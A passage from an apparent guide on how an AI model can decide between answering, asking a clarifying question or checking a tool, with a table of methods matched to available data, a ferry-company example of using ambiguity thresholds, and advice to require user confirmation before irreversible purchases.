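| A few hundred labelled turns but no token probabilities | The same score, estimated from repeated samples | More model calls and a rougher score |
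| 50 to 250 labelled conversations and access to the weights | ACT | It needs a reliable classifier and user simulator |
| Several hundred labelled conversations or more, and access to the weights | Ordinary fine-tuning first, then ACT if answers after questions are poor | A small model may still answer badly |
| Access to the weights but no labelled data | Training on generated labels, as in CLAIM | The labels repeat the mistakes of the models that made them |
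| Wrong answers are expensive, and a delay is acceptable | Value-of-information reasoning, as in REVOIR | Many model calls for each decision |
| Most missing facts are in a database | A choice between acting, asking and checking, first by prompt and then by measured uncertainty | The assistant needs reliable tools |
| The cost of a question varies by user or task | A threshold outside the model, or a model trained to follow stated costs | Someone has to set the costs |

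Several rows may apply to one service. A ferry company with 300 labelled requests could use one ambiguity score with two thresholds, a high one for questions about the timetable and a low one for bookings. If the company finds in its logs that the assistant asks at the right times but gives wrong arrival times, it needs a model that answers better or a program that does the arithmetic, because a new threshold won't correct the answers.

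The program should require the user's confirmation before any action that nobody can undo, such as a non-refundable purchase, whatever the score. Even a model that chooses correctly 99.8% of the time makes about 20 wrong choices in 10,000 requests.
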